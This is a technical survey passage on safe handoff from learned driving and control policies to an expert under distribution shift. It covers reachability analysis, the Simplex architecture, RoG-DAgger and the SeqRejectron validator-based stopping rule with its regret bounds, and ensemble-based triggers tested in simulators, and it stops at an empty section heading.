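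Steering makes the calculation harder, because a car that cannot stop may still be able to swerve. In moving traffic, we also have to predict what other drivers will do. If we allow for anything an oncoming driver could do, almost no position on a two-lane road counts as safe, but if we assume that all drivers keep to their present course, we will count some unsafe states as safe.

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the edge systematically by working backwards from failure. Let R_h be the set of recoverable states at step h. In discrete steps, the calculation runs as follows:

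1. At the end of the episode, put every state that is not a failure into R_{H+1}.
2. Go back one step. Put a state into R_h if it is not itself a failure and some action keeps every possible next state inside R_{h+1}.
3. Repeat until step 1.

In the ten-step drive, a car that is fast at step 5 has failed, but one that is fast at step 4 can still brake and be slow at step 5. The continuous version replaces the sets with a function that measures the worst-case margin to failure, computed from the Hamilton-Jacobi differential equation. The resulting region is guaranteed for a given model and range of disturbances, such as gusts of wind.

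As Goel and colleagues note, the method requires an accurate model of the dynamics. The computation also grows quickly with the number of variables. Describing a car by two position coordinates, heading and speed, with 100 grid points for each, takes 10⁸ points, and adding a second car raises this to 10¹⁶. Control barrier functions avoid the full calculation. An engineer chooses a function that is positive inside a safe region and constrains each action so that the function's value cannot fall below zero. This approach still needs the model, and finding a suitable function for a complicated system is difficult.

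The reachability calculation can also include states from which the expert would fail, because a state belongs to R_h if some action works, whether or not the expert would choose it. To find the states from which a particular expert succeeds, we would need a formula for that expert's actions to use in step 2, and nobody has such a formula for a human driver.

The Simplex architecture avoids this by choosing an expert that has a formula. It pairs a complex controller, which performs well but nobody can verify, with a simple trusted controller, such as a linear feedback law. Engineers compute in advance a region of states from which the trusted controller keeps the system safe. In every control period, a decision module checks whether one more action by the complex controller could take the system outside this region. If so, the trusted controller takes over immediately. At step 4 of the ten-step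 drive, the module would find that one more fast step leads to a crash, and would switch just in time.

The check looks one period ahead because a module that switched only after the system had left the region would always be a step too late. If a switch takes several periods to complete, the check has to look correspondingly further ahead.

Simplex fails if the trusted controller's region is based on a wrong model, if the sensor readings are wrong, or if the switch takes longer than planned. Engineers can compensate with a smaller region, but then the system switches when there is no danger and loses much of the complex controller's performance. A wrong model is the weak point for a learner that faces unknown dynamics, because the region computed for M can be much too large in N, as the snow example shows.

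*Fading Expert Guidance* (Lu, Alcan and Kyrki, 2023) uses a related arrangement for overtaking in a simulator. A planner optimises the path, and when it can no longer find a feasible plan, a monitor switches to one of three simple controllers, which follow the car ahead, slow down and merge back, or speed up and merge back. Because the switch comes after the planner has failed, recovery depends on whether the simple controllers can still handle the situation. Lu and colleagues use the arrangement only to guide training and remove it from the finished system.

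### RoG-DAgger: when the expert's answer comes too late

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an expert has no good action left in the moments before a crash in CARLA, a driving simulator. The aim was to improve SimLingo, a learned driver that steers from a front camera. As in DAgger, the learner drives until a takeover, and the expert's behaviour around the takeover becomes new training data. The expert is PDM-Lite, a program that reads the positions of surrounding vehicles directly from the simulator.

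In a preliminary run, the expert took over whenever SimLingo had a collision. For each recorded moment before the collision, Zhong and colleagues generated PDM-Lite's plan and simulated it with a simple model of the car's motion. If the simulated car still crashed, the plan was useless as a training label for avoiding the collision.

| Moments examined | Samples | Expert's plan still collides |
|---|---|---|
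| Last 20 frames (1 second) before takeover | 5,568 | 43.2% |
| Last 40 frames (2 seconds) before takeover | 9,565 | 29.6% |
| 40 frames after takeover | 20,845 | 0.47% |

If the one-second sample is the later half of the two-second sample, the rate in the earlier half is about 11%. Most of the unrecoverable moments would then fall in the final second, as one would expect near the edge of what the expert can recover from. The 0.47% after takeover is weaker evidence than it looks, because collisions triggered these takeovers and the expert was driving away from an accident that had already happened.

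Zhong and colleagues suggest that the expert is part of the problem. PDM-Lite follows a precomputed route and responds to a predicted collision mainly by braking fully, without checking whether braking is enough. In one scenario, it begins to merge into slow traffic, predicts a collision, brakes and crashes. An extended expert in the same scenario brakes and also shifts its path sideways in two stages, and stops without a collision. This shows that the state was not an inevitable collision state, and that the boundary between recoverable and unrecoverable states depends on which expert takes over.

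They also blame late takeovers and hazards visible to the expert but not to the camera. The extended expert therefore plans only around vehicles in the learner's field of view.

The new takeover rule asks whether a solution still exists. It comes into play when PDM-Lite predicts a collision and calls for an emergency stop:

1. The motion model tests full braking on the current path. If this avoids the collision, the learner keeps control.
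2. Otherwise, the program searches for a shifted path. It moves the path away from the other vehicle in steps of 0.2 metres, up to 3 metres, and rejects paths that stray too far from the lane. Inside junctions, it also tries half and a quarter of the current speed as alternatives to stopping.
3. If it finds a collision-free plan and the predicted collision is less than 1 second away, the expert takes over. For a collision 1 to 1.5 seconds away, it takes over if the search succeeds in two of four consecutive frames.
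4. If the collision is less than 1 second away and the search finds nothing, the expert takes over anyway and brakes.

Zhong and colleagues call the latest state that still has a collision-free plan the estimated point of no return. They want the expert to take over close to it, because the learner learns most about recovery from those moments. In one of their examples, the expert takes over 0.05 seconds before the predicted collision, moves the path 0.5 metres to the right, halves the target speed and avoids the other car. A program in a simulator can take over this late, but a handoff on a real road would need far more margin.

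Even with this rule, many takeovers came too late for the search to succeed. Takeovers under the rule supplied 23.1% of the training set. More than a third of that data, or 8.7% of the training set, came from takeovers where the search had failed.

On Bench2Drive, a set of short test routes, the retrained driver successfully completed 73.5% of routes, compared with 67.3% for the original SimLingo. With every change except the new takeover rule, it completed 69.9%. A conventional DAgger run with PDM-Lite as the expert reached only 66.7%, even though PDM-Lite drives better than the extended expert (92.3% against 81.8%). An expert's own driving record is therefore a poor guide to how much a driver learns from its interventions. These results measure the retrained driver alone, with no expert to take over, so they support the rule as a way to collect data but are little evidence of its safety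 as a handoff rule.

The motion model assumes that other drivers do not react, and it searches only a small set of plans. These limits would matter more in a real handoff. A state classified as solvable may end in a crash if another car changes course, and the search may miss an escape that exists. Zhong and colleagues therefore warn against treating their estimate as a physical boundary.

### Staying recoverable or staying with the expert

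The control-engineering methods and RoG-DAgger all try to compute which states are recoverable. The learner may then drive differently from the expert, and even save time by doing so, as long as the expert could still rescue the car. In the ten-step drive, a perfect calculation lets the learner drive fast until step 4 and lowers the total cost by 0.1. But the calculation requires predicting what the expert will do after the handoff and knowing the dynamics of N, which Goel and colleagues treat as unknown.

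Their alternative follows from the bound with C_max. If the learner hands over before its first mistake, the expert receives a state that the expert's own driving could have produced. The expert then faces the same prospects as if it had been driving all along, so nobody has to compute whether the state is recoverable. If the learner makes a mistake before handing over on 2% of drives, switched regret is at most 0.02 · C_max, whatever the dynamics are.

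This protection is only relative to the expert. If the expert crashes on 5% of drives in N, a switched policy with zero regret may crash just as often. The approach therefore assumes that the expert's path is safe enough. Footage from N offers some support for this, because each recorded drive that ends well shows that the expert could get through the states in it. The support is weak for rare dangers, because a hundred drives could easily pass without a crash even if the crash rate were 1%.

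Staying with the expert is also a strict rule. The loss from each difference is unknown, so the rule treats a harmless difference like a fatal one. In the ten-step drive, the learner disagrees with the expert at step 1, so a rule that stops before the first mistake would leave all ten steps to the expert. A rule based on recoverability would let the learner keep the first three steps. Some knowledge of the dynamics could narrow this gap, and Goel and colleagues propose, as future work, using partial knowledge of N to reduce unnecessary stops.

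Finally, staying with the expert requires the learner to notice an approaching mistake without any record of the expert's actions in N.

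## Stopping at the first disagreement: a learned handoff rule for deterministic policies

The learner has no record of the expert's actions in N, but the expert's policy fits the demonstrations from M. Given only those demonstrations, any policy that fits them could be the expert's. If all these candidates choose the same action, the expert must choose it too, but if they differ, the learner has no way to determine which one to copy. Goel and colleagues base SeqRejectron, their algorithm for deterministic policies, on this observation.

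### From demonstrations to a stopping rule

The algorithm works with a finite class of policies, Π, which the engineer fixes in advance. Its main guarantee assumes that Π contains the expert's policy. The data are m recorded drives from M and n filmed drives from N.

1. Keep every policy in Π that chooses the recorded action in every recorded state from M. This set is the version space, and it always contains the expert's policy.
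2. Pick any policy in the version space as the base policy, π₀.
3. Replay the version space on the filmed drives from N and note the step at which each policy first disagrees with π₀. Use these steps to choose a small set of validator policies, Φ.
4. On the road, compute the actions of π₀ and of every validator at each step. While they all agree, take that action. At the first disagreement, hand over control before acting.

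Step 3 needs neither the expert's actions nor the dynamics of N. A deterministic policy's action depends only on the state and the step number, so the recording is enough to work out what each policy would have done in each recorded state. The recording must include every input the policy uses, so dashcam footage is not enough for a policy that steers by lidar.

In the snowy bend example, suppose Π contains one policy that brakes on snowy bends and another that coasts on them. The two policies act the same everywhere else, so both fit the dry-road demonstrations. If the learner takes the braking policy as π₀ and the coasting policy as a validator, the car drives itself along the snowy straight and hands control to the expert at the bend.

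The outcome depends heavily on which policies the engineer put into Π. If every policy in Π that fits the dry-road data brakes at the bend, no validator disagrees and the car brakes. This is the right action if the expert's policy is in Π, because the expert must then brake too. If the engineer left out the coasting policy, the agreement is no evidence that the expert would brake.

### Why the learner cannot consult every rival

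The safest choice would be to use the whole version space as the validator set. The expert's policy would then be one of the validators, so the learner would always hand over by the time it first disagreed with the expert. But in a large class, some policy would disagree with the learner in almost every situation, so the learner would often hand over needlessly.

Suppose the drives in M fall into a million equally common kinds, and for each kind Π contains a policy that differs from the expert's only on drives of that kind. After 100,000 recorded drives, the learner has seen about 95,000 kinds, so about 905,000 of these policies still fit the data. If all of them were validators, the learner would stop on about 90% of its drives in M, although each policy is wrong on only one drive in a million. With 189 validators, it would stop on at most 190 of the million kinds, including the one on which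 π₀ may differ from the expert.

However, with a small set, the stop may come too late. A stop is late if the learner is still driving when π₀ first chooses a different action from the expert. A stop at that step is in time, because the handoff comes before the action. The table shows the step at which each of three rivals first disagrees with π₀ on four filmed drives of ten steps each.

| Policy | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
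|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | never | 7 | never |
| B | never | 4 | 6 | never |
| C | 5 | 4 | never | 9 |
| Stop with A and B as validators | 3 | 4 | 6 | never |

If C is the expert's policy, the validators A and B stop in time on the first three films. On film 4 they never stop, although π₀ departs from the expert at step 9, so the share of late stops is one in four. If A or B is the expert's policy, no stop is late. The learner does not know which of the three policies is the expert's, so it needs a set of validators that does well in all three cases.

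### Why a few validators are enough

Rejectron runs for at most 1/ε rounds because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* (2023) explains, each new rival removes more than a fraction ε of the test examples from those Rejectron answers.

The same count gives a much worse bound for drives, because each new validator may move the stop only one step earlier on the same drives. The stop can move at most H steps on each of the n recorded drives, and each round moves it at least one step earlier on more than εn of them, so the search could run for almost H/ε rounds. If 1,000 rivals each first disagree at a different step, a search that finds them in order from the latest disagreement to the earliest would add all 1,000.

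Goel and colleagues remove the dependence on H with a game between two players, here called the challenger and the guard. The challenger picks a rival from the version space, and the guard picks K validators. The challenger's score is the share of filmed drives on which the validators stop later than the rival alone would. Both players may choose at random, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem it makes no difference which player has to reveal their probabilities first.

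So let the challenger go first and announce a probability distribution p over the version space. The guard's reply is to draw K validators independently from p itself. On any one film, the rival and the K validators then supply K+1 stopping steps, all drawn independently from the same distribution. The validators are late only if the rival's step is strictly earlier than all the others. By symmetry, each of the K+1 draws is equally likely to be the strict earliest, and at most one of them can be, so

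Pr(the rival is strictly earliest) ≤ 1/(K+1).

Ties only lower this probability. The bound holds on every film, so it also holds on average over all films, whatever p the challenger announced.

By the minimax theorem, the guard can do equally well when going first. Some distribution q* over sets of K validators therefore keeps the expected share of late stops at or below 1/(K+1) against every rival in the version space. The expert's policy is one of these rivals, and the learner doesn't need to know which.

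K = ⌈1/ρ⌉ validators (1/ρ rounded up) are enough to keep the expected share below ρ. For ρ = 4%, this gives 25 validators. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the drive or the number of policies.

The guarantee for q* holds on average over random sets, so a single set could do worse. The algorithm therefore aims for an average of η/2, where η is the largest share of late stops allowed on the films. By Markov's inequality, the share for one set drawn from q* exceeds η with probability less than 1/2. The algorithm draws k = ⌈log₂(5/δ)⌉ sets and combines all their members. The combined set stops as soon as any of the k sets would, so its share of late stops can exceed η only if every set's share does, which has a probability of at most δ/5. For δ = 0.05, k is 7.

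### Finding the validators

The minimax theorem proves that q* exists but doesn't give a way to compute it. Goel and colleagues approximate it by playing the game for many rounds. In each round, the guard draws K validators from the challenger's current distribution, and the challenger then moves probability towards the rivals that would have stopped earlier than this set. After the last round, the learner draws at random from the sets from all rounds.

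If the challenger updates its distribution with a no-regret algorithm, one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight, the result approaches q*, with a remaining gap of ξ. For a million policies and δ = 0.05, the paper's formulas give about 460,000 rounds to reduce ξ to 0.01. Hedge, a standard update, must score every policy in the version space in each round, which is infeasible for a neural network with millions of parameters.

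Another method adds random noise to the scores and then needs only the best rival in each round. Finding it amounts to multiple-instance learning, in which a learner classifies bags of examples and a bag is positive if at least one example in it is. Here, a bag holds the states of one film up to some step, and it is positive if the rival disagrees with π₀ on at least one of them. Goel and colleagues admit that this is an unusual problem and that practical solvers for it may not exist. In their simulated test, they chose the validators with a heuristic instead.

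### From the recordings to new drives

So far, the bounds on late stops apply only to the n films. They must also hold on new drives and on drives where the learner itself acts.

A stopping rule consists of π₀ and at most k⌈2/η⌉ validators, all from Π. That allows at most |Π|^(k⌈2/η⌉+1) different rules. Define Z as the logarithm of this number plus a term for the desired confidence:

Z = (k⌈2/η⌉ + 1) · ln|Π| + ln(5/δ).

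In M, every validator matches the recorded actions, so the rule stops none of the m recorded drives. If the rule stopped more than a fraction Z/m of the expert's drives in M, the probability of this would be at most (1 − Z/m)^m, which is below e^(−Z). Summed over all possible rules, this probability is at most δ/5, so with probability at least 1 − δ/5 the rule stops at most a fraction Z/m of the expert's drives in M. The same reasoning shows that the rule is late on at most a fraction Z/m of these drives.

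In N, the share of late stops on the films is at most η but not zero, so a different inequality applies. On new drives by the expert in N, the probability of a late stop is at most

p = η + √(2ηZ/n) + 3Z/n,

taking ξ as 0. With a positive ξ, η + 2ξ replaces η in this formula, while Z stays the same.

These statements still concern the expert's driving. Goel and colleagues transfer them to the learner's with a lemma they call prefix coupling. Let σ be the first step at which π₀ and the expert's policy choose different actions, or H+1 if they never do. The probability that a drive begins in a particular way is the probability of its starting state times the probability of each next state, given the previous state and action. Before σ, both policies choose the same actions, so these factors are the same. Any event settled by step σ or by the handoff, whichever comes first, therefore has the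 same probability under the learner as under the expert.

A late stop is such an event, because at step σ the learner has either called for a stop or not. So the learner is late on its own drives in N with probability at most p, although it has never driven there. In M, the learner stops in time with probability at most Z/m and makes a mistake before any stop with probability at most Z/m, so its stopping rate is at most 2Z/m.

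The limit on stopped regret then follows from the earlier bound with C_max, because a late stop means a mistake before the handoff. The resulting theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the random draws,

stopping rate in M ≤ 2Z/m

stopped regret in N ≤ C_max · p.

The theorem holds for any base policy π₀ in the version space. If π₀ drives badly on snow, the learner has less autonomy there because the validators disagree with π₀ more often, but the bound on regret stays the same.

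### A class of a million policies

For a class of one million policies, with δ = 0.05, ξ = 0 and m = n = 100,000, the value Goel and colleagues recommend, η = √(6k · ln|Π|/n), is about 0.076. This comes close to minimising the bound on regret. Each draw from q* then has at most 27 validators, so the seven draws have at most 189, and Z is about 2,630. The learner stops on at most 5.3% of its drives in M. Its stopped regret in N is at most 21.8% of C_max, of which 7.6 points come from η, 6.3 from the square-root term and 7.9 from 3Z/n.

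The table repeats the calculation for other amounts of data.

| Drives in each environment | Most validators | Stopping rate in M, at most | Stopped regret in N, at most (share of C_max) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 63 | 17.8% | 71.4% |
| 100,000 | 189 | 5.3% | 21.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 588 | 1.6% | 6.8% |
| 10,000,000 | 1,841 | 0.5% | 2.1% |

Using a hundred times as many drives lowers both bounds about tenfold. The bounds are weak by the standards of road safety. If a crash has cost C_max and everything else has cost zero, a bound of 21.8% allows more than one extra crash in every five drives. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand would take about 4.6 billion drives in each environment. A better algorithm might reduce the constants, but according to Goel and colleagues, no algorithm can improve on the 1/ε² growth in labelled data, because the lower bound for PQ learning also applies here.

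Every validator must also run alongside π₀ at each step. With 100,000 drives of data, the car's computer would evaluate up to 190 policies many times a second.

A class of a million policies is tiny compared with the class a modern neural network can represent. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 11 million instead of 13.8. To keep the bounds in the second row of the table, m and n would have to grow by the same factor, to about 80 billion drives each. Counting settings exaggerates the number of distinct policies, so the learner may do far better in practice, although the theorem doesn't prove that it will.

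### What certifying whole drives saves

The obvious alternative is to run Rejectron separately at every step of the drive. Goel and colleagues analyse this baseline for policies with two possible actions. For each step h, a classifier is trained to predict the expert's action from the states recorded at that step in M. Rejectron then uses unlabelled states to identify and reject suspicious ones. Half of the unlabelled states come from M and half from N, because an unnoticed mistake in M could also lead the car to an unfamiliar state and cause a stop there.

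If each classifier has a tolerance of γ, the stopping rate in M is at most 3Hγ and the stopped regret in N is at most 2HγC_max. The bounds include H because the proof sums the risk of a first error over all steps. For a drive of 1,000 decisions and a stopping rate of 5.3%, γ must be about 1 in 57,000. The data PQ learning needs grow with 1/γ², so the baseline needs about H² times as many drives as SeqRejectron for the same accuracy, a factor of a million in this example.

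SeqRejectron avoids this factor because it counts each drive only once, as stopped in time or late, however many steps the drive has. The length of the drive can still come back in through two other quantities:

- **The class.** If one network drives at every step, ln|Π| does not depend on H. If the learner chooses a separate rule for each of 1,000 steps from a million candidates, ln|Π| is 1,000 times as large, and so is the number of drives needed.
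- **The costs.** If every step can cost 1, then C_max = H and the regret bound grows with the length of the drive. The bound is free of the horizon only when costs are sparse, as when a drive incurs a single large cost for a crash.

The baseline has one practical advantage in that it needs only a standard learner that can cope with noisy labels, not a solver for multiple-instance problems. It is still an open question whether any method can have both the easier computation and the smaller data requirement.

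### The same bound for switched regret

Goel and colleagues prove this theorem for stopped regret. Prefix coupling gives the same bound for switched regret, though the derivation below is not in their paper. Drives without a late stop have the same probabilities and costs under the switched policy as under the expert alone, so they cancel when we subtract J_N(π*) from J_N(π^sw). By prefix coupling, the remaining drives, which have a late stop, have the same total probability under both policies. This probability is at most p, and each of these drives costs between 0 and C_max.

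Therefore, whenever the bound p on late stops holds,

−C_max · p ≤ J_N(π^sw) − J_N(π*) ≤ C_max · p.

With 100,000 drives in each environment, the switched regret, like the stopped regret, is at most 21.8% of C_max. The lower limit means that the learner also cannot do much better than the expert, because whenever it stops in time, it has done only what the expert would have done.

Goel and colleagues prove bounds on switched regret for stochastic policies, which include deterministic policies as a special case. For deterministic policies, however, their bounds shrink only with the cube root of m, while the direct argument gives a bound that shrinks with the square root.

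### When the expert is outside the class

The proof requires the expert's policy to remain in the version space after the first step of the algorithm. If Π does not contain the expert's policy, the version space may be empty, or it may contain only policies that are wrong in the same way.

To handle this, Goel and colleagues measure how far the class is from the expert. For each policy in Π, they consider the probability that it disagrees with the expert at any point in one of the expert's drives, and use the larger of the values for M and N. The smallest such value in the class is Δ. The modified algorithm picks as π₀ the policy that disagrees with the expert on the fewest recorded drives. Validators may now disagree with the recordings too, but the guard incurs a penalty Λ in the game for this. The algorithm draws only one set of K validators because combining several sets would multiply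 the errors due to the misfit. Its guarantees are therefore averages over this draw.

With unlimited data, the bounds become:

stopping rate in M ≤ (K + 1)Δ + 1/Λ

regret in N ≤ C_max · (Δ + ΛΔ + 1/K).

More validators catch more mistakes, which lowers the regret, but each one also adds false alarms. Setting K and Λ to about 1/√Δ balances the two effects and makes both bounds of order √Δ. If the best policy in the class departs from the expert on 1% of drives (Δ = 0.01), then K = Λ = 10 and each bound is 21%. If Δ falls to 0.01%, then K = Λ = 100 and each bound is about 2%.

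Limited data add terms to the bounds that shrink slowly, with the fifth root of m and the cube root of n. For a misfit of 1% and the earlier example's million policies and 100,000 drives in each environment, the best round values of K and Λ are both near 4. The bounds are then 49% for the stopping rate and 47% of C_max for the regret, both more than double the bounds for an expert inside the class.

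The square root is probably unavoidable. For single predictions, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that if the best classifier in the class errs on a fraction η of both training and test inputs, no learner can guarantee that its error and rejection rates are both below the order of √η.

Because Δ counts entire drives, it can be large even for a good imitator. A policy that disagrees with the expert in one state out of 10,000 may do so on up to a tenth of all drives of 1,000 decisions, and for Δ = 10% the best bounds are about 73%. The problem is worse for steering. If actions are angles to a tenth of a degree, almost any policy will differ from a human driver somewhere on every drive, so Δ is close to 1 and the bounds are uninformative. An engineer would have to group the angles into coarse classes and then argue that differences within a class do no harm. People also do not always steer the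 same way in the same situation, which calls for stochastic policies and a less strict test of disagreement.

### When different people drive in M and N

A company might record one test driver in a simulator for M and, for N, use dashcam footage of other people. Goel and colleagues show that the modified algorithm keeps its guarantees if a single policy in Π behaves like the test driver in M and like the dashcam drivers in N. Δ is then the larger of the two misfits for the best such policy, and the regret compares the learner with the dashcam drivers.

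The two drivers may therefore have different habits, provided these habits appear in different situations. If the simulator never has snow, it doesn't matter how the test driver would have handled it. But suppose the same kind of traffic light turns amber on 30% of drives in both environments, and one driver brakes while the other carries on. Any policy can match only one of them each time, so it must disagree with at least one driver on at least 15% of drives.

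The result assumes that one deterministic policy produced the footage from N. Footage pooled from many drivers meets this assumption only if they all take the same action in the same state. The derivation for switched regret still holds if the person who takes over at the handoff drives like the drivers in the footage. If the footage shows professional drivers and a tired commuter takes the wheel, neither the theorem nor the derivation covers the rest of the drive.

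### Footage of the first blizzard

Somebody must have filmed the expert in N before the learner enters it. This is realistic for a new city, where people have driven for years, but no films exist for a kind of storm that the expert has never driven through.

Goldwasser and colleagues study the same question for single predictions. They show that without unlabelled test examples, a learner cannot learn even simple classes such as intervals on a line. They point out that some systems classify their inputs in batches, so these examples are available before the answers are due. In other cases, a late rejection is still useful. A website can rerun its image detector every night and remove what it missed, and doctors can learn from a cluster of unusual lung scans after the fact. A car cannot correct a drive this way because its action at the bend has already changed the state, so footage of the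 first blizzard can protect only drives in later blizzards.

Without suitable films, the car may still stop in the first blizzard if one of its validators happens to disagree with π₀ there. But the algorithm chose those validators for other roads, so none of them is guaranteed to react to snow.

An engineer might instead use footage from a similar place, such as a colder country. Whether a stop would be late on one of the expert's drives depends only on the states in that drive, so the probability of a late stop differs between the filmed environment and the real one by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of the expert's drives in the two. If that distance is 10%, the bound on regret in the main example rises from 21.8% to 31.8% of C_max. However, nobody can measure the distance before the real blizzard arrives.

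### How often the car stops in N

Even with perfect footage, the theorem does not limit N's stopping rate. Goel and colleagues give a limit only when the shift is limited, using the three-part sum given earlier. With the million policies and 100,000 drives, the stopping rate in N is at most 24.5% plus the total variation distance between the states on the expert's drives in M and in N. Most of the 24.5% comes from p, the bound on late stops. If the distance is above 75.5%, the limit exceeds 100% and is uninformative.

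The company can use the films to estimate the handover rate more directly before it sends any cars to N. An engineer can set some films aside, choose the validators on the rest, and count how often the finished rule stops the held-out drives. By prefix coupling, the learner's stopping rate in N can differ from the expert's by at most p. If the rule stops 60% of the held-out drives, the learner will hand over on between 38% and 82% of its drives in N, apart from sampling error in the 60%.

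## Triggers tried in simulation and on vehicles

Goel and colleagues also have a version of SeqRejectron for stochastic policies, which they tried on a simulated spacecraft that has to land on a pad. The expert chooses its actions partly at random, so a single different action is not a sign of a mistake. The learner therefore adds up small differences between policies and hands over control when the total exceeds a threshold, θ, rather than stopping at the first disagreement.

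### A lunar lander in the wind

At each step, the rule compares the base policy's action probabilities, p, with each validator's, q. It uses the squared Hellinger distance,

d² = 1 − Σ √(p(a) · q(a)), summed over all actions a,

which is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability and 1 if they have no action in common. Suppose the base policy fires the engine with probability 0.5 and a validator fires it with probability 0.9, and each otherwise does nothing. The distance is about 0.106. If it stays there, the total passes θ = 2 at the nineteenth step, and the learner hands over before acting.

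The training environment M has no wind, and the lander starts with a weak random push. In the test environment N, wind blows to the right and the push is stronger. The expert is a neural network that Goel and colleagues tuned to land in N. The cost of a step grows with the lander's distance from the pad, its speed and its rotation. The worst possible flight has a total cost of 1.

They ran 20 trials. In each trial, the learner received 30 labelled flights from M and 30 unlabelled flights from N, and chose three validators. Raising θ had these effects:

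- The handoff rate in M fell steeply to almost zero.
- The handoff rate in N fell much more slowly.
- The average handoff came later.
- The cost of the switched policy in N rose towards the cost of the learner flying alone.

Goel and colleagues plot the switched cost next to the expert's average cost, so the gap between them directly measures switched regret. They consider θ = 2 a suitable setting, at which the learner reliably detects the shift and hands over control. At that setting, adding validators raised the handoff rate, mainly in N, but the effect soon levelled off.

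The average handoff time is harder to interpret than the other results because it counts a flight without a handoff as if the handoff came at the end. The average therefore rises when handoffs become rarer, even if none of them comes later.

Goel and colleagues prove a separate theorem for stochastic policies, but it does not cover the tested version, which uses a heuristic instead of solving the game between the challenger and the guard. The learner draws a pool of candidate policies at random, favouring those that fit the demonstrations from M. It replays the pool on the recordings from N and picks the candidate that differs most from the base policy, three times in a row. The expert may resemble a candidate that differs less, and the procedure does not limit how often the learner would then stop too late.

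At θ = 2, the theorem for stochastic policies would guarantee nothing even for the construction it was proved for. It limits the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's flights, up to the stop, to 3(θ + η), where η is the tolerance for late stops. This limit is above 6 when θ = 2, and the distance is always at most 1. The experiment is evidence that disagreement between policies is a useful signal, but the theorem does not explain why this threshold works.

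Choosing θ is also easier in the experiment than in practice. Plotting the cost curves that make θ = 2 look suitable requires knowing the costs in N, which the learner never observes. An engineer could still measure the handoff rate on fresh flights in M and choose the smallest θ that keeps it acceptably low.

### Ensembles and dropout

According to Goel and colleagues, the two main tools for detecting unfamiliar conditions are deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout. A deep ensemble is a group of networks that learn the same task from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout does something similar with a single network, repeating the prediction with different random parts of the network switched off. Both methods measure how much the predictions differ. When the difference exceeds a threshold, which engineers usually set by trial and error, the system slows down, takes a more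 cautious action or hands over control.

The method fails when the networks agree but are all wrong. At the snowy bend, ten networks trained on dry roads may all brake, because nothing in their training made them differ on snow. SeqRejectron, by contrast, searches for rival policies that differ there. A small spread in an ensemble therefore does not bound regret. A large spread is also ambiguous, because the networks may disagree about a choice that hardly affects performance.

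Neggatu, Houssineau and Montana (2025), in *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested an ensemble trigger on simulated robots. Their main policy learned by reinforcement learning, which uses recorded rewards to look for better behaviour than the recordings contain. The fallback is a policy cloned from the recordings. Ten networks, called critics, estimate the total future reward of an action. At every step, the system works as follows:

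1. Both policies propose an action.
2. The system takes the critics' median estimate for the main policy's action and subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread of their estimates.
3. If the result is at least as high as the median estimate for the cloned policy's action, the main policy acts. Otherwise, the cloned policy acts.

The threshold is therefore the estimated value of the alternative. The penalty is larger when all recorded episodes earned similar rewards, because such recordings give the main policy less evidence about other behaviour.

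Control can pass back and forth at every step instead of being handed off once, but a regret can still be calculated because the fallback has its own score. The last column of the table is the score of the cloned policy alone minus the score with switching. Scores are averages, and higher is better.

| Task and recordings | Main policy alone | Cloned policy alone | With switching | Regret against the cloned policy |
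|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, expert | 75.5 | 92.6 | 94.7 | −2.1 |
| Walker, expert | 26.7 | 108.2 | 105.4 | +2.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 5.3 | 110.6 | 37.8 | +72.8 |
| Hopper, medium quality | 100.7 | 51.5 | 101.8 | −50.3 |
| Large maze ("play" data) | 0 | 0 | 41.0 | −41.0 |

In the large maze, neither policy ever reached the goal alone, but the combination did in 41% of runs. Switching did badly on the hopper with expert recordings, scoring 37.8 when the cloned policy alone would have scored 110.6. Neggatu and colleagues explain that the recordings were so narrow that the critics became overconfident outside them. The spread of the critics' estimates stayed small where it should have been large, so the main policy kept control.

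They prove no bound on regret. Their rule compares acting with handing over control, so it comes close to measuring the effect of one more action, Q_h(s, a) − V_h(s). However, that difference is defined with the expert acting from the next step on, whereas the critics estimate value with the main policy acting. The critics can therefore undervalue an action that the fallback would have followed up well.

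### Expert advice at road junctions

Networks can also learn to predict how badly an action may turn out. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of prediction at junctions without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The learner controls acceleration and braking, and a separate controller steers along the route.

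An ensemble predicts the range of possible future rewards for each action, and its predictions provide two signals. The first is the disagreement between the ensemble's members, which is high in situations the learner has rarely met. The second is the spread among the worst predicted outcomes of the action the learner intends to take. This spread can stay high no matter how much the learner practises, for example when a building hides the crossing traffic. The expert takes over if either signal exceeds a set percentile of its recent values.

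A percentile threshold adjusts to the learner's progress without manual tuning, but it detects only moments that are unusual compared with the recent past. In a long blizzard, a run of high values would raise the threshold, so the trigger could stop firing while conditions were still dangerous.

Once called, the expert drives for a fixed number of steps, the commitment period, so that the learner can observe a whole manoeuvre. During the cooldown that follows, the learner cannot call the expert again and must practise alone. The expert is CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based program with access to the exact state of every vehicle. It drives only during training, for at most half of the steps, and the following success rates are for the trained learner driving alone. Traffic density is given as a percentage of the maximum number of vehicles.

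| Commitment and cooldown, in steps | Success at 75% density | Success at 100% density |
|---|---|---|
| No expert | 67.0% | 55.3% |
| 1 and 1 | 67.3% | 52.7% |
| 5 and 5 | 73.5% | 60.7% |
| 10 and 10 | 69.6% | 59.3% |
| 20 and 10 | 71.2% | 60.0% |
| 10 and 20 | 65.9% | 53.4% |

Giving advice one step at a time was no better than giving none. The best setting gained 5 to 7 percentage points, about one standard deviation across runs, and each setting had only three training seeds. A cooldown is a training device that would be hard to justify in a real handoff, because it withholds the expert for a fixed period whatever happens on the road.

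Abouelazm and colleagues also tested a trigger after training, with no expert available. The car braked to a stop whenever the second signal exceeded the 90th percentile of its values on a validation set. At 75% density, this raised the success rate from 73.5% to 76%. A driver trained with a different measure of disagreement reached 71% with the trigger, but the best setting for that measure reached 72.6% without it. Timeouts count as failures, as do collisions and leaving the road, so a trigger that stopped the car too often would have lowered the success rate.

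### Predicted "fear" with a moving threshold

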